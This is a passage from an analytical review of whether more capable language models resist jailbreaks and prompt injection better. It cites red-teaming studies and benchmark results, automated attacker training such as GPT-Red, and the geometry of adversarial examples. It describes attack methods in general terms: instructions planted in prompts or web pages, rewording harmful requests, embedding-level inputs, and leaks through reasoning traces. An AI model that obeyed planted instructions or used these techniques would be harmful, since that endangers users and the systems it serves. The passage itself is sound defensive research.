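These differences in robustness are real. Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded against each model and tried them on all the others. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, whereas none of the sampled attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded against Opus 4.5. But a model's score on a science exam is a poor guide to its robustness. Dziemian and colleagues think that the model's family and the way its developer trained it matter more.

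All these models are older than GPT-6 Astra and the other systems behind the recent results in mathematics. Robustness may improve faster at higher levels of capability. The low rates of successful prompt injection reported for Claude Opus 5 in 2026 are encouraging, but it is unclear how much is due to the model's abilities and how much to defence work.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute also measures how long its experts need to find a jailbreak that works reliably across many harmful requests. It compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. The first took 10 minutes to break and the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. But the institute has found such a jailbreak for every system it has tested.

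In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), one of the institute's researchers, attributes the large gains in robustness to companies' targeted investment in additional training and in separate programs that monitor for harmful conversations. He grants that more capable models tend to be a bit more robust. But he hasn't yet seen evidence that models improved mainly because they "understand the situation" well enough not to give harmful help, as people once expected.

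The best evidence for Davies's explanation comes from attacks on a single model. His team needed about five hours to get the model to help with biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes to get it to help with other kinds of harm. The model's general intelligence was the same in both cases, but its developer had put much more effort into preventing biological misuse than the other harms.

It's conceivable that the model understood the dangers of biology better than other dangers, but that wouldn't explain why new models from different companies took anywhere from 30 minutes to five hours to break. Part of the protection is also outside the model. If a separate program blocks a dangerous reply, the time needed to get past it reflects the security of the whole product, not how well the model understands the danger.

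If supporters of the capability view dismiss successful jailbreaks as weak evidence about comprehension, they can't also count the rise from 10 minutes to seven hours as a sign of growing understanding, because a refusal may only be a trained habit.

### More time to reason

Giving one model more time to reason before it answers avoids many of these difficulties. Its parameters and defence training stay the same, and the only change is in its inference-time compute, the computation it spends on this reasoning. More inference-time compute generally makes reasoning models better at hard problems, so it can raise capability without adding a defence.

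In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether longer reasoning made o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack. In one set of tests, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore anything inside a marked section of the prompt. The attacker controlled that section and tried to make the model answer 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. For a given amount of effort by the attacker, the success rate generally fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The researchers had not trained the models against these attacks. Results were similar in most tests where the attacker had planted instructions in a web page.

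They also asked 40 people to attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced.

| Level of reasoning | Success rate of attacks found at other levels | Average attempts needed for a success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (most) | 19% | 22.6 |

People needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest, although the levels in between hardly differed. This gain is useful but much smaller than the 40-fold increase that the UK AI Security Institute found between two products.

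The mathematics experiments are some of the best evidence for the competence defence, because the model learned nothing new between its failures and its successes. It could already solve the problem and ignore the marked text, and it did both more reliably when it had longer to work. When researchers removed the interference from memorised answers, the clock network also did better without learning anything new.

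There were important exceptions. More reasoning did little to stop attackers who could reword a harmful request until it was unclear whether answering would break the rules. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the rules and the scoring. In a few experiments, a little more reasoning made the attack more successful, but further reasoning defeated it. They think the model at first had too little computation to do what the attacker wanted, which in one case was to solve the problem and multiply the answer by seven.

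Another exception was attackers who had access to the model's internals and could feed it arbitrary numbers in place of words. With no limit on those numbers, they soon succeeded almost every time. Ordinary users can't do this, but the result shows that extra reasoning doesn't protect a model from every input. Zaremba and colleagues also found that an attacker could sometimes make a model reason less, which made it easier to fool.

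Reasoning helped other models less. In the first competition, it made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally more robust, and longer reasoning made almost no difference to o3-mini. When Dziemian and colleagues reused attacks on Kimi K2, 35% worked without reasoning and 30% with it.

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on 12 openly available reasoning models, varying the length of their reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words). As one of the models, QwQ-32B, reasoned for longer, the share of planted instructions it ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%. It also became better at keeping secrets contained in its own instructions. Longer reasoning barely changed how often the models refused harmful requests, much as Zaremba and colleagues had found.

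Wu and colleagues think the gains came mainly from their prompts, which told the models not to follow any other instructions in the material. Longer reasoning gave the models more opportunity to notice and apply this rule. If they are right, extra reasoning helps a model follow a rule it has been given, but may not make up for a rule that is missing or unclear.

They also found a way in which longer reasoning can hurt. Some products let the user read the model's reasoning, and a secret that appears there has leaked even if the final answer leaves it out. Suppose that each token has at least a small chance, p, of revealing something harmful. Then over L tokens

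> chance of at least one harmful token ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L

If p is one in 10,000, the chance is about 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000. When Wu and colleagues looked for planted instructions in the reasoning itself, one model's robustness fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer.

This matters for keeping secrets, but it isn't good evidence that the models understood less as they reasoned more. Wu and colleagues warn that the practical risk depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who plants an instruction usually wants the model to carry it out, so a model that considers the instruction at length and then ignores it has usually resisted the attack.

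### When reasoning can't repair what a model sees

The evidence that reasoning makes models more robust is weakest for images. Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 that could process images on a set of adversarial pictures made by other researchers. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attack success rate fell only from 46% to 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown, even though the pictures had been altered to fool a different model.

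McDonald and colleagues propose that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. They call this explanation the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis, or RICH. A model has to represent the input well enough to apply its instructions to it, so more reasoning helps little if the attack has already scrambled that representation. The hypothesis predicts that extra reasoning should help most in models that are already fairly robust.

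The test used three related models that answer questions about pictures: one with no adversarial training, one with a moderate amount and one with a lot. Each model was shown a picture containing a written instruction to be rude, and an attacker then altered the pixels to make a rude reply more likely. After 300 steps, the researchers measured how unlikely that reply still was, with higher numbers meaning more resistance.

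Three models received the same clear instruction to ignore text in the picture. It raised the most robust model's score from 12.4 to 21.1, but the middle model's only from 7.0 to 7.2. The instruction didn't help the undefended model at all, and the attack on that model succeeded.

A second experiment used a reasoning model with 20 billion parameters. More reasoning gave it little protection against altered pictures. After the researchers adversarially trained only the part that processes images, more reasoning helped considerably. One picture showed a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The original model mentioned the snout four times but described it as absent, and gave the wrong answer. The retrained model noted the snout 28 times.

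The original model apparently treated the snout as relevant and checked for it, but was wrong about what the picture contained. Repairing the vision component let the model make better use of its reasoning, which is experimental evidence for the possibility raised earlier, that a system may have a good concept but a flawed way of telling when it applies. This doesn't fully defend the model's understanding, because recognising a weevil is part of knowing what one is. But it suggests that the fault doesn't lie in reasoning ability, and that improving reasoning alone may not remove it.

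McDonald and colleagues report that differences in model size don't explain their results. When they weakened the attacks, bringing the altered pictures closer to what the less robust models had seen in training, extra computation began to help those models too, as the hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis is still fairly loose, because it is often hard to say in advance how closely an attacked input resembles a model's training data. Without an independent measure of resemblance, almost any failure could be explained by saying the input was too unfamiliar.

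### A test of capability alone

To show that capability alone brings robustness, researchers would need a family of models that range widely in ability, up to about the level of today's best. The models must have had either no training against attacks or exactly the same training against them. Outsiders can't easily run this experiment, because companies add safety training before they release their leading models. A company could run it on versions saved before that training.

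To compare models fairly, attackers would have to search each one for weaknesses separately. Reusing attacks found on an older model would make the newer one look more robust than it is. Measuring the attackers' effort in computation would have the same effect, because the computation needed rises automatically with the size of the target. The number of attempts or search steps is a fairer measure. The attacks should also continue until they succeed reasonably often against every model, since a success rate of zero may only mean that the attackers gave up too soon.

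The tasks should have answers that don't depend on whose instructions the model ought to follow. Suitable tasks include recognising pictures, comparing word lengths and solving mathematics problems that contain irrelevant text. To keep the test fair, each model should get as many tries at the altered problems as at the unaltered ones.

If capability alone is enough to make models robust, the number of attempts needed to fool a model should rise steadily with its ability on nearly all of these tasks, including those where Howe and colleagues found no gain. It should also rise for kinds of attack unlike anything in the model's training. A rise only on tasks like the film reviews would support the weaker claim that some kinds of skill make models more robust. For pictures, the critical result would be a more capable model that withstands optimised attacks without adversarial training of its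 vision component.

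## What it means that attack and defence improve together

Howe and colleagues found in their experiments that making language models larger did not, by itself, reliably protect them from attacks. But companies also train their models against attacks before release, and attackers respond by looking for new attacks. A model's measured robustness therefore depends on how advanced both the defences and the attacks are, which makes it harder to say what a robust model has learned.

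### Training on attacked text

Howe and colleagues then trained their classifiers adversarially, in rounds. In each round they attacked the current model to produce 200 new examples, added these to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 texts, some attacked and some ordinary. They strengthened the attack as training went on, because the models soon became very hard to fool with an attack of fixed strength.

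Five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. The protection held when the attacker took twice as many search steps as in training. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved, whereas image classifiers tend to lose accuracy when developers train them to resist attacks.

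Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, than smaller ones to become equally robust. They still needed more computation, because each round takes more with a larger model. Some of their advantage came from being more robust at the start. Models of all sizes improved at similar rates, so the initial gap persisted but did not widen.

### What a stronger defence costs the attacker

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate against a model with a given amount of adversarial training. For each size of model, the relation is roughly

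> A = c × D^s

where A is the attacker's computation per text, D is the computation the defender has spent on adversarial training, and c and s are constants. If s were 1, doubling the defence would force the attacker to double the attack. It was below 1 for every size they studied.

As an invented example, suppose s is one half, so A grows as the square root of D. A developer who spends a hundred times as much on adversarial training makes each attack only ten times as expensive. An attacker with ten times the budget cancels the improvement, and the developer has to increase spending another hundredfold to restore it.

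A developer trains a model once to protect every copy, while an attacker has to spend computation on each new text, so a developer might reasonably accept having to add more computation than the attacker does. But before adversarial training, an attacker needed only a millionth of the computation originally used to train Pythia models to fool them about half the time on the spam task. Adversarial training that used ten times as much computation as one such attack brought the attacker's success rate below 10%.

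Larger models might still favour the defender. If a model ten times as large needs the same number of training rounds, and an attacker needs the same number of search steps to fool it, neither side gains, because each round and each step takes about ten times as much compute. The defender gains if the larger model needs fewer rounds or the attacker needs more steps. Howe and colleagues found that the balance did shift towards the defender as models grew. If the trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it, but this extrapolates from classifiers with at most 11.6 billion parameters.

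Canale (2026) reanalysed the Pythia data in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* and found that the computation needed to bring attack success below 10% grows as the 0.60 power of model size. A model ten times as large therefore needs about four times as much computation.

### An attacker and defenders that train together

A fixed set of attacks has limited value for training, because a model can learn to resist those attacks and little else. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe how OpenAI tried to avoid this by training a language model to attack others while the others trained to resist it. They rewarded the attacker for prompt injections that worked and followed the rules of the exercise. They rewarded the defenders for ignoring the injection and finishing the user's task, because a model that refused every request would resist all attacks but be useless.

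The attacker's success rate rose when it found a new strategy and fell when the defender learned to resist that strategy. In early runs with only one defender, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks. David Wu has made the same complaint about the programs that attacked KataGo. Training against several defenders at once made the attacks more varied. The final run used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent commercial models.

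OpenAI then used the attacker, GPT-Red, in training GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 in a copy of the 2025 prompt-injection competition, with GPT-Red in place of the human participants. On average, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded, and the rate had fallen with each model since GPT-5.3. After correcting a grading error, the researchers found that GPT-5.6 also resisted every human attack from the original competition.

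GPT-5.6 scored lower on harder tests, resisting between 50% and 89% of the attacks. It had trained on the weaker half of a collection of GPT-Red's attacks, and the researchers kept the stronger half for testing. They also held back some sets of tasks and the whole field of agentic coding, in which a model works on software with little supervision. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

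These are good results, but GPT-5.6 was trained on many attacks from GPT-Red, which also supplied attacks for the test that produced the figure below 4%. The tasks in that test were new to GPT-5.6.

### The same models against other opponents

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 includes results for GPT-5.6 on a benchmark of different attacks. Gray Swan, the security company behind the original competition, developed the benchmark with the British and American government institutes for AI safety testing and several developers, including Anthropic. People devised attacks for 28 new scenarios, and the organisers selected 1,130 attacks that worked on many models.

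GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, barely improved on GPT-5.5 at resisting attacks. The chance that an attacker succeeded at least once in 15 attempts was 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 20.8% for GPT-5.5 and 2.0% for Opus 5.

Anthropic is reporting a comparison that favours its own model over OpenAI's, so the test conditions matter. It tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included safeguards. Any such safeguards should have favoured OpenAI. Anthropic also used the same attacks on every model, so nobody had searched specifically for the weaknesses of Opus 5 or GPT-5.6.

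Anthropic's card gives a single-attempt success rate of 3.1% for Sol, which agrees fairly well with the figure of less than 4% that OpenAI reported. But while GPT-5.6 looks much better than its predecessors against GPT-Red, it looks hardly better than GPT-5.5 against this collection of human attacks.

Even the ranking of the three versions of GPT-5.6 depends on the test. The first column of figures comes from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, and the second from Anthropic's card.

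| Version of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's tests, average success per attempt | Gray Swan benchmark, success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The columns measure success differently, so only the rankings are comparable. Sol is the easiest of the three to attack in OpenAI's tests, by less than a percentage point, but clearly the hardest in Gray Swan's.

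The ranking of Anthropic's models also changes. These figures are for models that reasoned before acting and had no added safeguards. The last three columns give the share of individual attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | Coding | Using a computer's graphical interface | Browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
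| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |

No two columns put the four models in the same order. The browsing column also shows a limit to Opus 5's perfect record in 129 browser scenarios, which Anthropic got with safeguards that check incoming text and block dangerous actions. Without them, attackers succeeded at least once in 11 scenarios against Opus 5 and in 71 against Mythos 5, which also had a perfect record with the safeguards.

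Later models seem to have improved a little further. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that it did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test, although it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the same group of agent tests. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol, which resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, which come from the user, and 97.13% of indirect ones, which arrive in material the model reads. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from PromptArmor, a security company with an interest in the problem, still records successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

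### When the target is more capable than the attacker

If results depend so much on the opponent, it helps to know what makes an opponent dangerous. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models try to jailbreak one another in more than 600 pairings. They first removed the attackers' tendency to refuse, so that attacks wouldn't fail simply because the attacker was unwilling. For each pairing they recorded the best success rate from four attack methods, with up to 25 attempts at each harmful request. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam.

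More capable models were better attackers, and their success rose almost in a straight line with their exam scores. More capable targets were harder to break. The success rate fell slowly as a target's score approached that of the strongest attacker, then quickly once the target was ahead. For a given target, Panfilov and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

> log( p / (1 − p) ) = k × g + b

where p is the attack success rate, g is the attacker's lead in capability, and k and b are constants for that target. Take invented values of 2 for k and 0 for b. An attacker that is level with the target succeeds half the time. If the target improves until it leads by one unit, the rate drops to about 12%. If the attacker then catches up, it returns to 50%, although the target is just as capable as it was when the rate was 12%.

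Greater capability can therefore make a model more robust against an attacker whose ability stays fixed, but not against one who improves equally fast. Panfilov and colleagues forecast that human attackers will become less effective as models overtake them. Their forecast assumes that people don't get better at attacking, but people can use the new models to help them attack.

Like other comparisons of released models, the study can't fully separate the effects of capability and defence work. Four early Llama models were much more robust than their exam scores predicted, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to heavy safety tuning. Later Llama models were more capable but didn't keep this extra robustness.

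General capability is also not the same as skill at attacking. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, and after special training it found working attacks in far more of the competition's scenarios than GPT-5.5 did. In Go, a more extreme case, KataGo lost to a program that was a far worse player. But that program had learned from a great many games against copies of KataGo, whereas Panfilov and colleagues' attackers had at most 25 attempts at each request. A lead in capability may protect a model from attackers with little experience of it but do little against one that has practised on it extensively.

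### Can results against an opponent measure understanding?

The success rate of attacks on a model can rise while the model stays the same. GPT-5.5 didn't change when OpenAI trained GPT-Red, but afterwards an attacker could find many more of its weaknesses. A stronger attacker doesn't make a model understand less, just as harder trick questions don't make a student understand less algebra. The success rate therefore can't simply be a measure of how well a model understands something.

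Robustness relative to attackers might still be a useful measure, as a chess rating is. Chess ratings come entirely from results against other players, but we still treat skill at chess as real. The difference between two players' ratings gives an expected score through the same kind of S-shaped curve that Panfilov and colleagues used. We could rate models in much the same way against a fixed panel of attackers.

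Ratings work only if results are roughly consistent, so that a player who beats a strong opponent can usually beat a weaker one. In the Go experiments, the adversary beat KataGo and a human novice beat the adversary, but KataGo would beat the novice practically every time, so no single number for each player could predict all three results. The changing order of the GPT-5.6 and Claude models suggests a milder version of the same problem, so a model's rating against one panel of attackers may be a poor guide to its rating against another.

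A sceptic could reply that only the measurement of risk depends on the attacker, which is true but incomplete. The worst-case risk defined at the start depends on the model, the data and the permitted changes, S, not on who is attacking.

The true worst case is too coarse a measure to show whether language models are getting better. Suppose that, for every current model and nearly every task, some permitted text would make the model fail. All the models would then have a worst-case risk close to the maximum, whether they could be broken in seconds or only after months of work by experts. They would differ in how much searching it takes to find a failure, which depends on the attacker's methods and knowledge of the model.

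The sceptics' premise that robustness hasn't risen along with capability therefore needs to be treated with caution. If attackers and defenders improve at the same rate, the measured success rate of attacks stays flat for years while models become far more resistant to any particular attacker. GPT-5.6 can resist all the attacks that people devised in 2025 and still fail against newer ones. So a flat success rate is poor evidence that models have learned nothing, and a falling success rate against old attacks is poor evidence that they are nearly safe from new ones.

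### Understanding or drill

Sceptics, who expect robustness to come free with the right concept, may also object that special training to resist attacks is only drill.

I think where the resistance came from settles very little.

People learn many concepts through examples and correction, including examples that teachers choose to catch them out. A medical student who has worked through a hundred misleading X-rays may well understand X-rays better as a result. The difference between drill and understanding shows in how the student handles a case that the training didn't cover.

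This gives researchers a test. Suppose adversarial training makes the attacks it covered take a hundred times as much effort. If a quite different kind of attack also takes about a hundred times as much effort, the model has learned something general. If the new attack takes only twice as much, most of what the model learned was specific to the attacks covered in training.

Howe and colleagues ran a version of this test. They trained models against an attacker that always added its string at the end of the text, then tested them against one that inserted it nine-tenths of the way through. Large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the string went at the beginning, the training did not effectively protect models of any size.

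A stray string is just as irrelevant at the beginning of an email as at the end, so a model that had learned to disregard irrelevant text should have been protected in both places. These models had therefore learned something narrower, although the larger ones had learned something broader than the smaller ones, as the capability view would predict. But the test with the string at the beginning may have been unfairly hard. These models process text from left to right, so only a string at the start can affect how they process the rest of the email. Howe and colleagues also ran that test only once, because it was expensive.

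Size didn't help with every kind of transfer. After small models were trained against random strings, the success rate of attacks using optimised strings fell from above 95% to below 75%. Larger models gained less. Howe and colleagues suspect that the training taught small models to handle inputs with odd endings, which larger models could already do.

GPT-5.6 partly passes the test. It resisted at least half of the attacks in fields and on tasks kept out of its training, which is more than drill on particular examples would explain and more than KataGo managed in its nine-round arms race. But it made no progress on Gray Swan's benchmark, which suggests that what it learned from GPT-Red carried over poorly to attacks that people devised. Schneier on Security describes the general situation similarly, saying that nobody can prevent prompt injection in every case but that developers are getting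 much better at blocking specific cases. A commenter disputed the first claim, pointing out that a model built to keep trusted and untrusted text apart might not have this weakness.

The three versions of GPT-5.6 did almost equally well in OpenAI's own tests, but Sol, the most capable, did much better than the other two against Gray Swan's attacks. OpenAI's tests probably resemble the models' training more closely. One explanation is that all three learned to resist attacks like those in their training, and Sol also learned something more general from it, much as Howe and colleagues' larger models coped better when the attack string moved. The evidence is only suggestive, because there are just three models and no public account of how their training differed.

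Robustness can also transfer widely to new attacks without showing better understanding. A model that resists every new prompt injection may have learned whose instructions to follow without learning to read any better. On the word-length task, a short program that counts the letters in the two words would resist every string placed after them, without any adversarial training. It would pass any test of transfer on that task, but hardly anyone would say it understands words.

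## Whether rare errors alone would produce the gap

A program that counts letters can be robust without understanding anything. A system might also understand its subject and err very rarely, yet fail almost every time an opponent picks the input. Whether this happens depends on how close the inputs that cause errors are to ordinary ones, and in spaces of many dimensions they can be surprisingly close.

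### Errors on a sphere

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a task in which a network has to classify points by which of two spheres they lie on. The spheres are in 500-dimensional space and have the same centre, with radii of 1 and 1.3. Each input is a list of a point's 500 coordinates, and anyone can find the right answer every time by squaring the coordinates and adding them up.

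"Adversarial Spheres" describes a network that was trained on 50 million points from two concentric spheres and made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. The search for errors moved only along the sphere, so every input tried was legitimate. Starting from a random point on the inner sphere, it found an error at an average distance of only 0.18. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

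Most of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to the equator, wherever one puts the poles. A cap around one pole that covers 1% of the surface therefore stretches almost to the equator, which brings it near most other points. No other arrangement of the same number of errors would keep them farther away on average. Gilmer and colleagues proved that, for a given error rate, the average distance to the nearest error has an upper limit that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of dimensions, whatever the model. Their search found no errors in fewer than 100 dimensions.

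### The Gaussian case

The calculation is easier for noisy pictures, which Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, analysed. Take one picture and add random noise to each of its brightness values, drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with standard deviation s. Let m be the share of these noisy versions that the model gets wrong. If m is below one half, a classical theorem guarantees that

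> median distance from a noisy picture to the nearest error ≤ s × z(1 − m)

Here z(1 − m) is the number that a standard normal variable falls below with probability 1 − m. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values.

Suppose the errors fill all the space beyond a flat boundary. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary affects whether a noisy picture crosses it, and that part is a single normal variable with standard deviation s, however many values the picture has. If 1% of noisy pictures cross, the boundary must be 2.33s from the original picture. Half of the noisy pictures are at least as close to the boundary as the original is, so they lie within 2.33s of an error. By the theorem, at least half would also lie within that distance for any other arrangement of errors with the same total probability.

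The noise itself is far longer, because every value adds to its length. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388, so the noise is about 388s long.

| Share of noisy pictures the model gets wrong | At least half of noisy pictures lie within this distance of an error | As a share of the noise's length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33s | 0.6% |
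| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72s | 1.0% |
| 1 in a million | 4.75s | 1.2% |
| 1 in a trillion | 7.03s | 1.8% |

Cutting the error rate ten-thousandfold, from 1% to one in a million, only about doubles the guaranteed limit on the distance to the nearest error. If s is ten brightness steps, a model that errs once in a million times has an error within a distance of 47.5 of most noisy pictures. Spread evenly over the picture, a change of that size is about an eighth of a step per value, which is too small to see.

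The derivation makes no assumption about how the system works. If its conditions hold, the same limit applies to a person, a neural network and a faulty calculator with the same error rate. Any fallible system would then show a large gap between average-case and worst-case performance, whether or not it understood anything. The sceptics' argument that a concept protects whoever has it would hold only for someone who never made a mistake in applying the concept.

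A nearby error is also harmless until somebody finds it. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, distinguishes whether nearby failures exist from whether a given attack can reach them. People may make errors on inputs close to what they ordinarily see, but no attacker can calculate what change to the input would cause one.

Real networks behave much as the calculation predicts. Ford and colleagues tested classifiers of small pictures and of large photographs, and found errors at roughly the distances that a flat boundary would imply. In one case they added noise with s = 0.08 to a photograph of a panda, and the network classified 0.1% of the noisy versions as a miniature poodle. If the boundary were flat, the nearest "poodle" error would be 0.246 from the original photograph, and an attack found one at 0.189. But when any wrong label counted as a success,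 an attack needed a change of only 0.024, which made the network classify the photograph as an indri, a kind of lemur.

The calculation also explains why networks tolerate random noise so much better than attacks of the same size. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) measured the difference in *Is AI Robust Enough for Scientific Research?*. GoogLeNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89% on the original pictures, 89% when every pixel value moved up or down at random by a fixed amount, and 18% when an attacker chose the directions. They found a similar contrast in a weather-forecasting model.

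### Real photographs are not Gaussian

The Gaussian guarantee is about errors on noisy pictures, whereas average-case performance is about ordinary photographs. Rare errors on photographs would have to lie near most photographs only if photographs had a property called concentration of measure, which means that any set holding even a small share of the inputs lies close to nearly all the others. Spheres and Gaussian noise have this property in high dimensions, but photographs might not.

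Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested this on real datasets in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. They fixed the share of pictures that would be errors, then looked for the set of errors that an attacker could push the fewest other pictures into. They drew boxes around dense clusters of pictures and counted everything outside the boxes as an error. On CIFAR-10, one such set contained 5.9% of the test pictures, and 18.1% were either already in it or could be pushed into it by changing each pixel by up to 8 brightness steps.

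Rare errors therefore don't have to be close to most photographs. The undefended network on the RobustBench leaderboard has about this rate of ordinary errors but fails on every attacked picture. By this measurement, geometry accounts for at most about 18 points of that 100% failure rate, and the limit could be lower because Mahloujifar and colleagues searched only some of the possible regions.

They also compared their result with the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which got 53% of attacked pictures wrong. A region with a similar share of ordinary errors grew to cover only 29% of pictures. The best defended classifier now gets only about 6% of ordinary pictures and 26% of attacked ones wrong, so much of the earlier vulnerability was avoidable.

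The results for handwritten digits are mixed. With a limit on the change to each pixel, the best region had an attacked error rate of 8.3%, not far below the 10.7% of a real network. With a limit on the total change, the region's rate was 2.1% and the network's was 20%. Gilmer and colleagues had checked their own theory in a similar way, by constructing a set of errors that covered 1% of the digits and was on average 6.59 away from a digit, whereas an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors only 1.3 away.

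These regions are hypothetical, and nobody has shown that a network could learn to keep its errors inside them. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) makes a related objection, that measuring concentration ignores the labels and so gives an unrealistic limit on robustness. A real classifier is more likely to err on a cat that looks like a dog than in whichever part of the space would least reduce its robustness. The best achievable robustness may therefore be lower than Mahloujifar and colleagues' figures suggest.

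In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart the classes are. Any two CIFAR-10 training pictures with different labels differ by at least 54 brightness steps in some pixel. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 steps therefore leaves a picture within 8 steps of its own class and at least 46 from any other. A classifier that picked the nearest class would never fail, provided the gap holds for all possible pictures, not just those in the dataset. But it would need to know every possible picture of each class, so the result shows only that perfect accuracy and robustness are compatible, not that anyone can train a network to have both.

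High dimension seems to matter in some way. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, compared the same images at different resolutions. As resolution rose, attacks became easier, even though each class occupied an exponentially smaller part of the space, contrary to what the concentration theorems usually assume. The researchers leave open whether this comes from the geometry of the data or from the design of the networks.

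### What this gives back to the sceptic

Undefended classifiers fail far more often than any known geometric result requires. Something else must explain the additional failures, and a lack of understanding is one candidate. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the sphere theorem alone probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples.

One example from the sphere task fits the sceptics' view well. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network, which squares 500 numbers, multiplies each square by a weight and adds up the results. It classifies every possible point correctly if and only if all 500 weights lie between about 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, its estimated error rate was about 10^-20, yet 325 of the weights were outside that range. On a typical point, the effects of the weights that are too high and too low cancel out,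 but an attacker can choose a point where they don't.

Here the adversarial examples did show that the network had not learned the rule, and no ordinary test would have revealed this. Ordinary training can also make a network lose the rule. When the researchers started with entirely correct weights and continued training, the average loss fell, but after 1,000 steps they could find errors again. The training rewarded greater confidence on typical points, regardless of what happened on the worst ones.

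### Robust learning can need far more data

With enough data, the simpler network found 500 correct weights, and its adversarial examples disappeared. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that robustness can need much more data than ordinary accuracy does.

A hypothetical example shows why. Pictures have 10,000 pixels and belong to one of two classes. Each pixel averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, but the learner doesn't know which class averages 1 at any pixel. Random grain with a standard deviation of 5 hides the pattern. The learner gets one labelled picture and uses its pixel values as weights, multiplying each by the matching pixel in a new picture and adding up the results. The weights are mostly grain, but the grain largely cancels out over 10,000 pixels, and the learner classifies more than 99.9% of new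 pictures correctly.

An attacker now moves every pixel against its weight by 0.5, half the distance from a class's average to the midpoint between the classes. Because the grain makes the weights large, the combined effect is about twice the signal the learner relies on, and nearly every answer is wrong. If the learner averages 100 labelled pictures instead, the grain in the weights shrinks to a tenth. The same attack then removes only about half the signal, and nearly every answer is still correct.

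In Schmidt and colleagues' version, one training example is enough for 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs, whatever the number of dimensions, d. If an attack can change each pixel by up to a fixed amount, the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly as the square root of d, and no learning method can do much better. But the need for extra examples depends on the kind of data. In a second model, where every pixel is either black or white, rounding the altered pixels back to black or white removes it.

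Results on CIFAR-10 are what we would expect if training data were too scarce. Schmidt and colleagues' network classified nearly all its training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of new ones. Much larger training sets have since raised robust accuracy, though it still appears to level off below 100%.

This explanation fits the capability view, since a learner could be learning the right pattern but have seen too few examples. Sceptics can reasonably reply that the proof assumes a learner who starts with no idea what the pattern is. A child who sees one panda already knows a great deal about animals, and that knowledge may be why the child needs so few examples.

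### When weak evidence predicts well

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which accuracy and robustness conflict no matter how much data the learner has.

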